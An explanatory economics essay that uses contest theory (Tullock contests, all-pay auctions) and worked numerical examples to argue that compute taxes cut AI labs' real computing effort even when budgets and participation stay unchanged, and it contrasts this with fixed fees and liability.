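# Why higher costs do little to deter competitors in winner-take-all races

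## The claim, and the kinds of cost it covers

Economists call a competition a contest when every participant bears the cost of its effort, win or lose, and more effort raises the chance of winning. Examples include patent races, lobbying campaigns and bids to host the Olympic Games. The prize is how much more winning is worth to a participant than losing. If the first or best participant takes all or nearly all of it, the contest is winner-take-all. Many people who follow artificial intelligence think its leading developers are in such a contest, where whoever first builds a capable enough system gets the market, or something more valuable, and the rest get little.

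According to a common argument, a modest tax or fee won't slow a winner-take-all race. Suppose the prize is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and competing for it costs $10 billion. Competitors will pay another billion or two and keep racing. They will change course only when the added cost is so high that racing is no longer worthwhile, and then they will drop out altogether. If this is right, a government that wants a slower race should set hard limits instead of taxes.

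The claim has a strong form and a weak form, which are easy to confuse. In the strong form, extra cost has no effect on effort until it stops the race, so any steady decline in effort as costs rise is enough to refute it. In the weak form, costs change behaviour only a little over the range that governments would actually enact. This allows for some response, and it could be true of a 10 per cent tax and false of a 100 per cent one, so only measurement can settle whether it holds.

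In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) come close to the weak form when they warn that firms may treat a tax as a price of doing business and carry on as before. They don't quantify this risk. Elsewhere in the survey they call taxation "highly effective at shaping behaviors", so they clearly don't think this is the normal case.

### What a cost can change

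A lot of the disagreement comes from people not saying what a higher cost is supposed to change. It could change participation (whether to be in the race at all), outlay (the money a participant spends on effort, including any tax), or real effort (the physical quantity of input that money buys). For an AI lab, that input is mostly computing power.

The number of competitors, their spending and their real effort can respond differently to a tax. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on chip time at $2 per chip-hour, which buys 5 billion chip-hours. The government then adds a tax of 50 cents per chip-hour, raising the price by 25 per cent. If the lab keeps buying 5 billion chip-hours, its spending rises to $12.5 billion and its real effort stays the same. If it keeps its budget at $10 billion, it can buy only 4 billion chip-hours, and $2 billion goes to the treasury. The number of labs in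 the race doesn't change in either case. In the second case the lab's budget doesn't change either, even though it now has a fifth less computing power.

The usual way to express this is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a one per cent change in another. The tax drives neither lab out, but their elasticities of real effort differ. The lab that buys the same number of chip-hours regardless has an elasticity of zero. The lab that sticks to its budget has an elasticity of minus 1, so its effort falls in proportion as the cost rises.

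This also exposes a gap in the common argument. A lab can decide whether to race by comparing the whole prize with the whole cost, but that comparison doesn't determine how many chips it should buy. That depends on whether another billion dollars of chips would raise its chance of winning enough to be worth a billion dollars. A lab chasing an enormous prize will already have bought chips until the next billion was barely worth spending. At that point, a change in price can considerably affect how many chips it buys, however large the prize. The theory of contests addresses how large this effect is.

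In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a commentary for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that the two goals of an AI tax, slowing AI and raising revenue, conflict, so a tax that raises real money can probably do little to slow AI down. The goals do conflict, but the conflict becomes severe only at rates high enough to destroy most of the tax base. In the example, the lab with the fixed budget pays $2 billion in tax and also cuts its chip-hours by a fifth.

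### Four kinds of cost

Governments can make a race more expensive in many ways. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists options for American local, state and federal authorities, from data-centre water fees to a tariff on AI chips and a tax on robotaxis. He groups them by what they tax and notes who pays. For studying races, it is more useful to sort measures by which part of a competitor's cost-benefit calculation they change, and to include some that aren't taxes.

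The simplest kind raises the unit cost, the price of one more unit of real effort. One example is a compute tax, which is charged on the computing power used to train or run AI models, per chip, per chip-hour or per unit of output. Chip tariffs and taxes on data-centre electricity work the same way. Virginia's lawmakers have approved an electricity tax of this kind, which Faivre and Cen believe is the first in the US. A competitor can reduce its bill by buying less or by getting more out of what it buys. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a company that finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) with half the arithmetic operations, which halves its bill under a tax on operations. They consider this a defect because they want a tax that tracks the economic value AI displaces. In a race, it matters because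 chips are a proxy for progress, and taxing them rewards a lab for needing fewer.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax, a percentage surcharge on sales of a finished model's output. They would exempt sales to other businesses to avoid distorting AI development, and the tax would not apply to training. It is therefore a poor example of a unit cost for a racing lab, though people often discuss it as a form of compute tax. It mainly affects what a lab can later earn from its customers.

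A fixed cost, by contrast, does not depend on the amount of effort. Examples include licence fees, mandatory audits, and any compliance work that a lab must do once, whether it trains one model or ten. Paying a fixed cost does not change the price of the next chip, so in the simplest case it affects a lab's decision about whether to race but not how hard. It also weighs more on small participants. Faivre and Cen make this point about regulation generally, noting that large firms can afford compliance teams, while smaller ones have to hire consultants or build the capability from nothing.

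Other measures, most obviously taxes on profits and windfalls, shrink the prize. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, so a higher rate would cost them nothing today. It would reduce what they can expect to keep if they win. Gordon and Patel say that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, say much the same of economic rents, which are returns above what it takes to induce an activity.

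In a contest, the effect of a tax on winnings depends on how it treats the losers. Suppose the government takes half of the winner's gains and gives no racer any relief for its spending. Each racer then chooses its effort exactly as if the prize were untaxed and chips cost twice as much, so the tax acts like a tax on compute. If instead every racer can deduct its spending in full, and the government refunds losers half of what they spent, the tax halves both the prize and the cost of racing, and each racer chooses the same effort as it would with no tax.

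Liability is a cost that a racer pays only if something goes wrong. A developer liable for harm done by its models owes nothing when it buys the chips, but it may owe damages later. It can reduce that risk by racing less or taking more care, and it may discount a distant lawsuit heavily if it expects the race to be over by then.

Actual laws mix these kinds of cost. Many proposals, for instance, exempt firms below some size. Faivre and Cen warn that firms near the threshold may relocate, restructure or stay just under it, so that a small change in the tax could produce a large jump in behaviour. This jump would look like the cliff in the strong form of the claim, but it would result from the tax's design and be little evidence of how racers weigh a prize.

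### The compute-tax dispute of 2026

In mid-2026, the question of how higher costs would affect AI moved from seminars into American politics. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), a summary of an early May *Wall Street Journal* article, quotes the economist Anton Korinek as saying that the compute tax had become "much more mainstream in the last three months". Half a year earlier, he said, people heard of it only in select circles.

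Supporters of a compute tax wanted different things from it. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* opposes the tax but fairly divides its supporters into those who want to slow AI down and those who want to replace the tax revenue that will vanish if machines take over paid work. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, was in the first group. He called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", a statement Michel quotes and attacks in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. The fullest account of Johnson's reasoning outside the *Journal* is a Chinese-language article, *從另類變主流 算力課稅將成美國選戰新訴求*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Johnson thought the tax would weaken a company's incentive to replace tens of thousands of employees with a data centre, at a time when the technology industry was doing too little to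 create new tasks for people. Representative Casar wanted the tax both to slow job losses and to pay for a jobs programme. Senator Elizabeth Warren's version, as Jacobs describes it in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, was an excise on data centres that rises with their size and energy use, partly to offset higher household electricity bills.

A fairly broad group of economists and think tanks opposed a tax on AI compute. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, objected that the same chips serve drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax would raise the cost of all of them. He also thought heavy taxation might push American AI development overseas. Korinek and Lockwood compared a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, though they accept token taxes on final consumers. (Korinek held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's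 economic advisory council when they published.) In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, says it expects the tax to slow productivity growth and push investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. It also argues that the tax would do little to protect government revenue, and that the mass unemployment it is meant to address is unlikely.

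None of these people says that AI companies would ignore the tax. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, agrees with Johnson that taxing something reduces it, so automation would slow. He thinks this is a bad goal because computing power is an input to nearly everything else, and taxing inputs shrinks the economy. The objection that the tax would harm users also assumes that it would reduce the use of computing power. If it didn't, the drug companies would pay more, but the drugs wouldn't be delayed.

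The relocation objection is closer to the claim about races. ITIF's statement that an American tax "would not hinder global AI development" sounds like the same claim, but ITIF's reason is that the work would go elsewhere. A lab that moves its data centres to the Gulf to save on tax is responding to costs. If every country introduced the same tax at once, the relocation objection would disappear, while the claim that costs do little to deter racing competitors would be no stronger or weaker.

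Johnson's argument also concerns a different group, employers choosing between staff and software. They aren't racing anyone for a decisive prize in AI, so they will respond to price in the ordinary way. A compute tax could slow the adoption of AI across the economy while barely affecting the race between the labs that build it, or the reverse. The 2026 dispute was mostly about adoption, so it does little to show whether higher costs deter racers.

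### What the money buys

A modest tax would be small next to current spending on AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts worldwide capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and the chips in them) at close to $1 trillion. Michel cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending for next year to argue that even if a 100 per cent tax changed no one's behaviour, it would not cover the federal deficit.

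Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though their share is growing. A general compute tax would therefore, for now, fall mainly on other users. This supports objectors who worry about the tax's effect on drug discovery. It also means that a drop in total chip sales after such a tax would be weak evidence that the leading labs had slowed.

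A frontier lab mainly buys time on specialised chips, in its own data centres or rented ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh writes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that the computing power a lab uses roughly triples every year, and that it has kept doing so in 2026 while rental prices rose. Labs use some of this power to train large general-purpose models and adapt them afterwards, and some for inference, which is running the finished models for customers. Inference brings in money that helps pay for the training and research that move a lab forward in the race, and as Dwarkesh understands it, inference takes a growing share of the chips.

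The split matters when measuring real effort. A lab facing a higher price per chip-hour could protect its training runs by serving fewer free users or charging more for its products. Its total chip-hours would fall, but its position in the race might hardly change. A lab with little revenue and few customers could not do this, and would have to cut training almost at once.

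## A higher price for each unit of effort

How many chip-hours a lab buys after a price rise depends partly on its rivals, because buying less does not hurt its chances if they cut back too. Economists usually model this with the Tullock contest, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 in his work on lobbying. Each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so a lab with 30 per cent of the chip-hours has a 30 per cent chance of the prize. In the basic version, everyone chooses effort once, without seeing what the others choose.

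He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, give drug development, election campaigns and bitcoin mining as examples. Mining fits the model almost exactly, since a miner with a tenth of the computing power wins about a tenth of the rewards. AI labs fit more loosely, but the model does describe a race in which more computing power helps without guaranteeing victory, which is roughly what people mean by an AI race.

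### Four labs and a $1,000 billion prize

Suppose n identical labs compete for a prize worth V to each of them, and a chip-hour costs c. One lab buys x chip-hours, and all the labs together buy X. The lab's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spends:

(x/X)V − cx

Buying one more chip-hour costs c. It also raises the lab's chance of winning, by (X − x)/X². (The lab's own total and the industry's total both go up by one, so the gain shrinks as the lab's share grows.) The lab keeps buying until the extra chance is worth only what the chip-hour costs:

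V(X − x)/X² = c

Since the labs are identical, each buys the same amount and X = nx. Putting that into the equation gives each lab's real effort:

x = (n − 1)V/(n²c)

Multiplying each lab's effort by the price c gives its outlay, (n − 1)V/n². Each lab wins with probability 1/n, so its expected profit is V/n minus the outlay, or V/n². Corchón proves in the survey *The theory of contests* that this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which no lab would want to change its effort while the others kept theirs.

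Of the three formulas, only the one for effort includes the price c. For example, suppose four labs compete for a prize of $1,000 billion and pay $2 per chip-hour before a 50 per cent tax.

| For each lab | No tax | 50 per cent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip-hour | $2 | $3 |
| Chip-hours bought | 93.75 billion | 62.5 billion |
| Outlay, tax included | $187.5 billion | $187.5 billion |
| Tax paid | none | $62.5 billion |
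| Chance of winning | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Expected profit | $62.5 billion | $62.5 billion |

All four labs stay in the race because each still expects the same profit. Each spends as much as before but gets a third less computing power.

Contrary to the common argument, the labs would do better to cut back than to pay the tax and carry on. If all four kept buying 93.75 billion chip-hours at $3, each would spend $281.25 billion for a one-in-four chance of $1,000 billion, and expect to lose $31.25 billion. If only one refused to cut back, its share of the chip-hours would rise to a third. It would still expect a profit of about $52 billion, but that is some $10 billion less than if it had cut back with the others.

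### Why the price drops out

A lab in this example has a 25 per cent chance of winning. If it buys 1 per cent more chip-hours, its chance rises by about 0.19 percentage points, which is worth $1.875 billion. Whatever the price of a chip-hour, the purchase costs 1 per cent of what the lab already spends, so it is worth making only if the lab spends less than $187.5 billion.

The same result follows if each lab chooses a budget instead of a number of chip-hours. If every lab pays the same price, a lab's share of the chip-hours equals its share of total spending. The price of chips therefore doesn't affect how the labs choose their budgets, and a tax changes only how many chips each budget buys. *The effect of competition in contests* (2024) makes the same substitution in a more general model, where contestants differ in ability and each knows only its own. With that substitution, the results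 about spending hold for any cost function.

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, find a similar result for people who take costly actions, such as earning a qualification, to show that they are more able than others. Making the qualification harder to earn lowers the level people reach but leaves their total cost unchanged. In one winner-take-all case with N candidates, Frankel and Kartik calculate that people spend (N − 1)/N of the benefit on proving themselves, the same fraction as in a Tullock contest. For the four labs, that is three quarters, or $750 billion of the $1,000 billion.

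In section 1's example, the lab that stuck to its budget had an elasticity of real effort of minus 1. In a Tullock contest, this is the profit-maximising response, provided the rivals face the same price rise.

The price also has no effect on how many labs want to enter. Corchón considers people who could do something else with their time and money, and who join the contest until the expected profit from it matches the alternative. If the alternative yields $62.5 billion, four labs enter for a $1,000 billion prize, at $2 per chip-hour or at $3. (A fixed cost is different, because it comes straight out of that $62.5 billion.)

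A government that taxes such a race also avoids some of the conflict that Gordon and Patel saw between slowing AI and raising revenue. A 50 per cent tax takes a third of each lab's constant outlay, and a 200 per cent tax takes two thirds. As the rate rises, revenue keeps rising and chip-hours keep falling. The labs are no worse off on balance, because they would otherwise have spent the money on chips that only cancelled out their rivals' chips.

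*Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1999) studies taxes on firms that lobby for a prize, including taxes on profits as well as on lobbying. It finds conditions under which the taxes raise revenue without reducing either the firms' effort or their profits. In its proportional contest, a firm's chance of winning depends on its share of total lobbying expenditure, so effort is measured in money rather than in a physical quantity such as chips. Applying the result to AI labs with "effort" read as computing power would therefore give the wrong answer for a compute tax.

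### A larger prize

The 50 per cent tax still cuts the chip-hours each lab buys by a third if the prize doubles to $2,000 billion. Each of the four labs then spends $375 billion, which buys 187.5 billion chip-hours without the tax and 125 billion with it. A bigger prize therefore doesn't make the tax trivial, and in absolute terms the cut is twice as large as before.

A larger prize raises the level of effort but leaves the elasticity of effort with respect to its price at minus 1. The size of the prize therefore helps predict how much labs will spend, but is little help in predicting whether a tax will slow them.

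It also makes the evidence hard to interpret. If a 50 per cent tax arrives in the same year that the labs come to think the prize is worth 50 per cent more, they will buy exactly as many chip-hours as before and spend 50 per cent more money. Without the tax they would have bought 50 per cent more chip-hours, but the unchanged purchases would look like proof that the tax did nothing.

Spending may not rise in proportion to the prize when the prize is very large. Dickson et al. point out that an extra dollar matters less to someone who stands to win a great many, so contestants put in relatively less effort when the stakes are large. That would reduce spending on a $2,000 billion prize, but the price of effort still wouldn't affect how much the labs spend, as long as they weigh a dollar of cost the same way at every price.

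### What changes the elasticity

The elasticity of minus 1 depends on every chip-hour costing the same. If the cost of effort is instead c times x to the power k, with k above 1, a lab that doubles its effort more than doubles its cost. This might happen if it has to find sites and electricity in a hurry. Repeating the derivation gives an outlay of (n − 1)V/(kn²), which still does not depend on the price parameter c. Effort is now proportional to c to the power −1/k, so its elasticity is −1/k.

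*Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) contains an instance with k = 2, in which the effort of identical contestants varies with the square root of the prize divided by the cost. Frankel and Kartik get the same exponent of 1/k in their signalling model. The cuts in real effort look like this:

| Power k | 10 per cent tax | 50 per cent tax | 100 per cent tax |
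|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 per cent | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1.5 | 6 per cent | 24 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 2 | 5 per cent | 18 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 3 per cent | 13 per cent | 21 per cent |

Steeply rising costs are therefore a reason to expect a weaker response, which gives the weak form of the claim some support. With k = 3, the effect of a 10 per cent tax would be hard to detect. But the response shrinks smoothly, and there is no tax rate below which it vanishes.

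Labs buy things other than compute. Suppose a lab spends 70 per cent of its budget on compute and 30 per cent on researchers, and keeps those shares when prices change. A 50 per cent compute tax still cuts its chip-hours by a third, but the lab keeps all its researchers, so its combined effort falls by about a quarter. If researchers can easily replace chips by finding more efficient ways to train models, chip-hours will fall by more than a third and progress by less than a quarter.

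Progress may also depend less than proportionally on compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that divide up a given stock of computing power, and assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a third less research compute slows research by 18 per cent at any given level of capability. The figure comes from an illustrative scenario and wasn't estimated from data. Still, the difference between the two percentages shows why someone concerned with chip use and someone concerned with the speed of AI could disagree about how much the same tax achieved.

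Revenue from customers has the opposite effect. Corchón allows the prize to grow with the total effort of all the contestants. This is mathematically the same as each chip-hour earning its owner a fixed sum whoever wins the race, as chip-hours used for inference do. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 and earns 50 cents. The net cost is $1.50, and each lab in the four-lab example buys 125 billion chip-hours. A tax of $1 raises the net cost by two thirds, to $2.50, so each lab cuts its chip-hours by 40 per cent. Its outlay, including the tax, falls from $250 billion to $225 billion.

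So a lab that earns money from its chips responds more to the tax than one whose only expected return is the prize. This assumes the first lab can't charge its customers more. If it could pass on the whole tax, its net cost wouldn't change and neither would its effort. Competition for customers makes it harder to pass on the tax. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI growth and renewable energy with two developers who choose how capable to make their systems and then what to charge. The model has no decisive prize. Competition lowers what each developer earns from further capability, which makes both more sensitive to the cost of energy than a single developer would be.

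### When the highest effort wins for certain

A race for a decisive technology may be less forgiving than a basic Tullock contest, in which the lab with the most chips often loses. The model can reflect this with a parameter r, which measures how strongly a lead in effort improves a lab's chance of winning. Each lab's chance becomes its effort to the power r, divided by the sum of all the labs' efforts, each raised to the power r. Corchón's formulas then give an outlay per lab of r(n − 1)V/n², where n is the number of labs and V is the value of the prize. This outlay still doesn't depend on the price of a unit of effort. With four labs, a $1 trillion prize and r = 1.33, each lab spends $250 billion and expects no profit.

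As r grows without limit, the lab with the highest effort wins for certain, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction. No lab can then settle on a fixed budget. If a lab knew that its three rivals would spend $200 billion each, it would spend $201 billion and win. Its rivals would then outspend it in turn, until one lab reached $1,000 billion and the others did better by spending nothing. In equilibrium, the labs choose their budgets at random. With four labs, the chance that any one of them spends less than a sum b is the cube root of b/V.

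This formula works because the chance that all three rivals spend less than b is b/V. A lab that bids b therefore expects to win b, which is what it pays, so its expected profit is zero for any budget up to $1,000 billion. Half the time a lab spends less than $125 billion, and occasionally it spends nearly the whole value of the prize. On average, each lab spends $250 billion and the four together spend $1,000 billion.

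A compute tax changes none of these sums. The lab with the biggest budget still has the most chips, so the labs choose their budgets from the same range with the same probabilities. The average budget buys 125 billion chip-hours at $2 each and about 83 billion at $3. A 50 per cent tax therefore cuts average effort by a third, even in the most extreme winner-take-all contest. Labs with no expected profit would expect to lose money if they also had to pay a fixed fee, but a tax on each chip-hour doesn't cause that loss.

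### The odds of winning

A tax on every lab doesn't make any one lab more likely to lose the race, though a lab might fear that it will. As the table for the four labs shows, if each lab's effort falls by a third, each lab's share of the total stays the same.

The same result holds when the labs' costs differ. Suppose one lab pays $2 for a chip-hour and the other pays $2.50 for one that is just as useful. Corchón's formula for unequal contestants gives the first lab a 55.6 per cent chance of winning. A 50 per cent tax raises the prices to $3 and $3.75, but the chance stays at 55.6 per cent because it depends only on the ratio between the two costs. A flat charge of $1 per chip-hour would instead raise the prices to $3 and $3.50, which narrows the gap in percentage terms and lowers the first lab's chance slightly, to 53.8 per cent.

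Taxing only one lab reduces total effort much less than taxing all of them. If one of the four labs pays a 25 per cent tax and the others pay nothing, its chance of winning falls from 25 per cent to about 12 per cent. It cuts its chip-hours by 56 per cent, but its rivals raise theirs by 11 per cent, so total effort falls by only 6 per cent. At 50 per cent, the taxed lab stops competing, and the other three expand until total effort is just 11 per cent lower than with no tax. The same rate on all four would have cut total effort by 33 per cent.

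This quantifies the objection to taxing AI in one country. A lab that bears a cost alone responds very strongly, while the race as a whole hardly slows. The claim that labs would barely respond to a tax is therefore inconsistent with the claim that a national tax would let foreign rivals win.

These results assume that scaling everyone's effort by the same factor leaves the odds of winning unchanged, as it does in a Tullock contest. This property is among the axioms that He and colleagues use to single out the Tullock form. Corchón discusses other models, in which the odds depend on the gap between contestants' efforts instead of the ratio. In those models, the price does affect outlay. With two identical labs, and costs that rise with the square of effort, a 50 per cent tax in the simplest such model cuts both effort and outlay by a third, while in the equivalent Tullock contest it cuts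 effort by 18 per cent and leaves outlay unchanged. If AI races depend on absolute leads, the labs should respond to costs more than the standard model implies.

### A contest with a price for compute and a risk of disaster

Most of these models leave out the risk that the race ends in disaster. Gan's includes it, but the labs there divide up a given stock of compute instead of buying it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes this risk in a contest where labs buy compute at a price of r per unit (a different r from the one above). Each lab splits its compute between performance and safety. A lab's performance is a constant times its performance compute raised to the power β, which matches how neural networks have improved in experiments. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance.

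Safety, written s, is the odds that a lab doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. It rises with safety compute to the power α and falls with performance to the power θ. If θ is 1, a system that performs 1 per cent better has 1 per cent lower odds of being safe, unless the lab spends more on safety. The winner gets a prize of 1 and the losers get nothing. After a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every lab loses d. Jensen and colleagues run the model with independent risks from every lab, and again with a risk from the winner only.

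The researchers could not solve the model with algebra, so they used a computer to adjust each lab's choices in turn until no lab wanted to change. They first claim that when the labs are identical, raising the price of compute for all of them makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

This is because a higher price reduces both performance compute and safety compute. Less performance compute makes systems weaker and easier to keep safe, but less safety compute makes them less safe. If both shrink by the same factor, the odds of safety change by that factor to the power α − θβ. Jensen and colleagues illustrate the claim with α and β both at 0.5, which puts the threshold at θ = 1. If a 50 per cent tax cut both kinds of compute by a third, then with these values each lab's odds of safety would improve by about 22 per cent at θ = 2 and worsen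 by about 10 per cent at θ = 0.5.

Nobody knows which side of the threshold real labs are on. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, which would favour a higher price. They also cite experiments in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. These results suggest that α and β may be close, but they provide little evidence about θ. So a compute tax that slows every lab may still not make the race safer, and to judge whether it would, a government would need to know more than the elasticity of chip-hours.

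Their other claims concern prices that differ between labs. If disasters are costly to the labs, a large enough subsidy to a single lab can make a safe outcome as close to certain as one wants. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can use its subsidized compute for safety. A small subsidy, however, may make the race more dangerous.

The third claim concerns subsidies to a lab that gets more performance from the same compute. When any lab can cause a disaster, a moderate subsidy to this more productive lab is worse for safety than the same subsidy to its competitor if θ is low, and better if θ is high enough. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive lab is better whenever θ is above −1. In the paper's example with a strong trade-off, though, giving no subsidy was safest.

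The fourth claim is that if labs disagree enough about how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the lab that thinks safety is hard. If the labs differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one with less to lose, because the lab with more to lose will cut fewer corners to keep up with a subsidised rival.

These claims are less secure than the algebra of the Tullock contest, because Jensen and colleagues checked them at many parameter values and call them robust observations, not proofs. More importantly for deterrence, labs in their model can't enter or leave the race, so a price rise can change how much compute a lab buys and how it divides that compute, but can't drive the lab out. They say the model probably describes poorly the extreme cases in which a lab would prefer not to produce at all.

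### Budgets hold steady and computing power falls

The common argument is right about participation in these models, and largely right about spending. A uniform tax on each chip-hour drives nobody out of a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction, and it leaves spending unchanged as long as the prize is fixed and the odds depend on relative effort. Outsiders can most easily see budgets and the list of competitors, so they could reasonably conclude that the tax had failed, even though the same spending now buys fewer chip-hours.

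The claim is wrong about computing power, because real effort falls with the first dollar of tax and with every dollar after that. This refutes the strong form of the claim for a tax on each unit of effort. The weak form depends on the size of the tax and on how steeply costs rise. In the basic contest, a 10 per cent tax cuts chip-hours by 9 per cent at most, which a government might fairly call small, but a 50 per cent tax cuts them by a third.

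These results also assume that the whole tax is passed on to the labs in the price of chips, but sellers may absorb some of it when chips are scarce and they have room to do so. The results further assume that each of the four labs can find $187.5 billion to spend on a one-in-four chance of winning. A lab that can't is limited by its budget and already buys fewer chip-hours than the contest alone would lead it to buy.

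## Fixed costs, liability and the point at which a racer leaves

A fixed cost doesn't affect how many chip-hours a lab buys if it stays in the race. It only reduces the $62.5 billion profit that each of the four labs racing for $1,000 billion expects. A flat fee of $60 billion per lab would therefore raise $240 billion without slowing any of them. The 50 per cent compute tax raises about as much, $250 billion, but cuts chip-hours by a third.

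Above $62.5 billion, the four labs can't all make money. One of them leaves, and the other three race harder because each now has a one-in-three chance of winning. If the fee keeps rising, the same thing happens again:

| Fee per lab | Labs left | Outlay per lab, without the fee | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $62.5 billion | 4 | $187.5 billion | $750 billion |
| $62.5 billion to $111 billion | 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion |
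| $111 billion to $250 billion | 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion |
| $250 billion to $1,000 billion | 1 | almost nothing | almost nothing |

The strong form of the claim is nearly right for a fixed cost. The fee has no effect until it reaches a threshold, and then a lab drops out. The race continues after this first exit, which removes a quarter of the labs but only 11 per cent of the effort.

The size of the prize also matters here, unlike with the compute tax. The first lab leaves when the fee exceeds V/n², so doubling the prize doubles the fee needed to make it leave. A fee of $100 billion drives one lab out of a race for $1,000 billion but none out of a race for $2,000 billion.

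No ordinary audit or licence would cost $62.5 billion, but the threshold can be much lower. A lab that could earn $50 billion doing something else will leave once the fee passes $12.5 billion. The threshold also falls if a lead in computing power counts for more than it does in the basic Tullock contest, because the labs then spend more and keep less. Raising the parameter r from 1 to 1.2 cuts each lab's expected profit to $25 billion.

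It is also unclear which lab should leave. With a fee of $70 billion, three labs can make a profit but four can't, so each wants another to leave. If they must all decide at the same time without an agreement, each joins with a probability of about 95 per cent. All four then join about 82 per cent of the time, in which case each loses $7.5 billion. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision*, in which triathletes decide after the swim whether to continue, also allows for more than one equilibrium.

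### A fee when the highest effort wins

If two identical labs join an all-pay auction, they compete away the whole prize on average, so each expects to lose its entry fee. If only one joins, it wins the prize with almost no effort. A lab is therefore willing to join only if the prize multiplied by its chance of being the only entrant is at least the fee. In equilibrium, each of two labs stays out with probability F/V, where F is the fee and V is the prize.

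With a prize of $1,000 billion, a $10 billion fee keeps each lab out 1 per cent of the time. Both labs enter 98 per cent of the time, so their expected spending on effort falls by 2 per cent. The effect starts small and grows with the fee, with no threshold. A fee of half the prize would cut expected spending by 75 per cent.

With four labs, a lab has the race to itself only if all three rivals stay out, so the probability that each stays out is the cube root of F/V. A $10 billion fee keeps each lab out 22 per cent of the time. But expected spending falls by only 3 per cent, because at least two of the four labs nearly always enter, and two are enough to compete away the prize. The 22 per cent fall in the expected number of competitors therefore greatly overstates the fee's effect on spending.

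### A weaker third lab

Real competitors differ, and a fee small enough for the leaders to ignore may drive out a weaker lab. Suppose a unit of effort costs two leading labs $1 each and a third lab $1.80. In a Tullock contest for $1,000 billion, each leader has a 47.4 per cent chance of winning and the third lab 5.3 per cent. A lab's expected profit is the prize multiplied by the square of its chance of winning, which comes to about $224 billion for each leader. The third lab spends almost $50 billion for an expected profit of $2.8 billion.

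A uniform percentage tax leaves these odds and profits as they were, however high it is, but a fee of $3 billion removes the third lab. Total effort falls by only 5 per cent, because that lab was contributing little and the leaders carry on much as before. Each leader now has an even chance of winning and expects to make $247 billion after paying the fee, about $23 billion more than without the fee. Leading labs may therefore have a commercial reason to support a costly licence.

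The effect of a flat charge per chip-hour depends on why the third lab's costs are higher. If it pays $1.80 for a chip-hour that its rivals get for $1, a charge of $1 raises the prices to $2.80 and $2. That narrows the relative gap, so the third lab's chance of winning rises to 18 per cent and its expected profit from $2.8 billion to $31 billion. If it instead pays the same price but needs 1.8 chip-hours to do what its rivals do with one, it pays 1.8 times as much in charges for the same work, and the odds don't change.

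A cost that falls on the third lab alone is much harder for it to bear. It can stay only while its unit cost is below the two leaders' combined unit cost of $2, so an 11 per cent tax would drive it out.

### What the remaining labs do

Whether the remaining labs race harder after a rival leaves depends on how close the contest is. In a Tullock contest, a lab whose chance of winning is below even both before and after the exit buys more chips. A lab with better than even chances buys fewer, because it can now win comfortably with less. If three labs have unit costs of $1, $2 and $2.50, for example, their chances of winning are 64, 27 and 9 per cent. A $9 billion fee makes the weakest lab leave. The leader then cuts its effort by 4 per cent and the second lab raises its effort by 12 per cent, so total effort falls by 8 per cent. Total effort in this kind of contest always falls when an active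 competitor leaves, even the strongest.

Suppose that in an all-pay auction, winning is worth $1,000 billion to the first lab, $400 billion to the second and $380 billion to the third, and each unit of effort costs them $1. The third lab doesn't compete. The second knows it is likely to lose, so it spends nothing 60 per cent of the time, which allows the first to spend less. The formulas in Gale and Stegeman's *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (1994) give average spending of $200 billion for the first lab and $80 billion for the second.

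If the first lab had to leave, the other two would be almost evenly matched, and together they would spend about $370 billion instead of $280 billion. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) describes the same effect in politics, where a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude those who value the favour most. A government that shut down the front-runner to slow the race could make the remaining labs race harder, whereas shutting down the third lab would make no difference.

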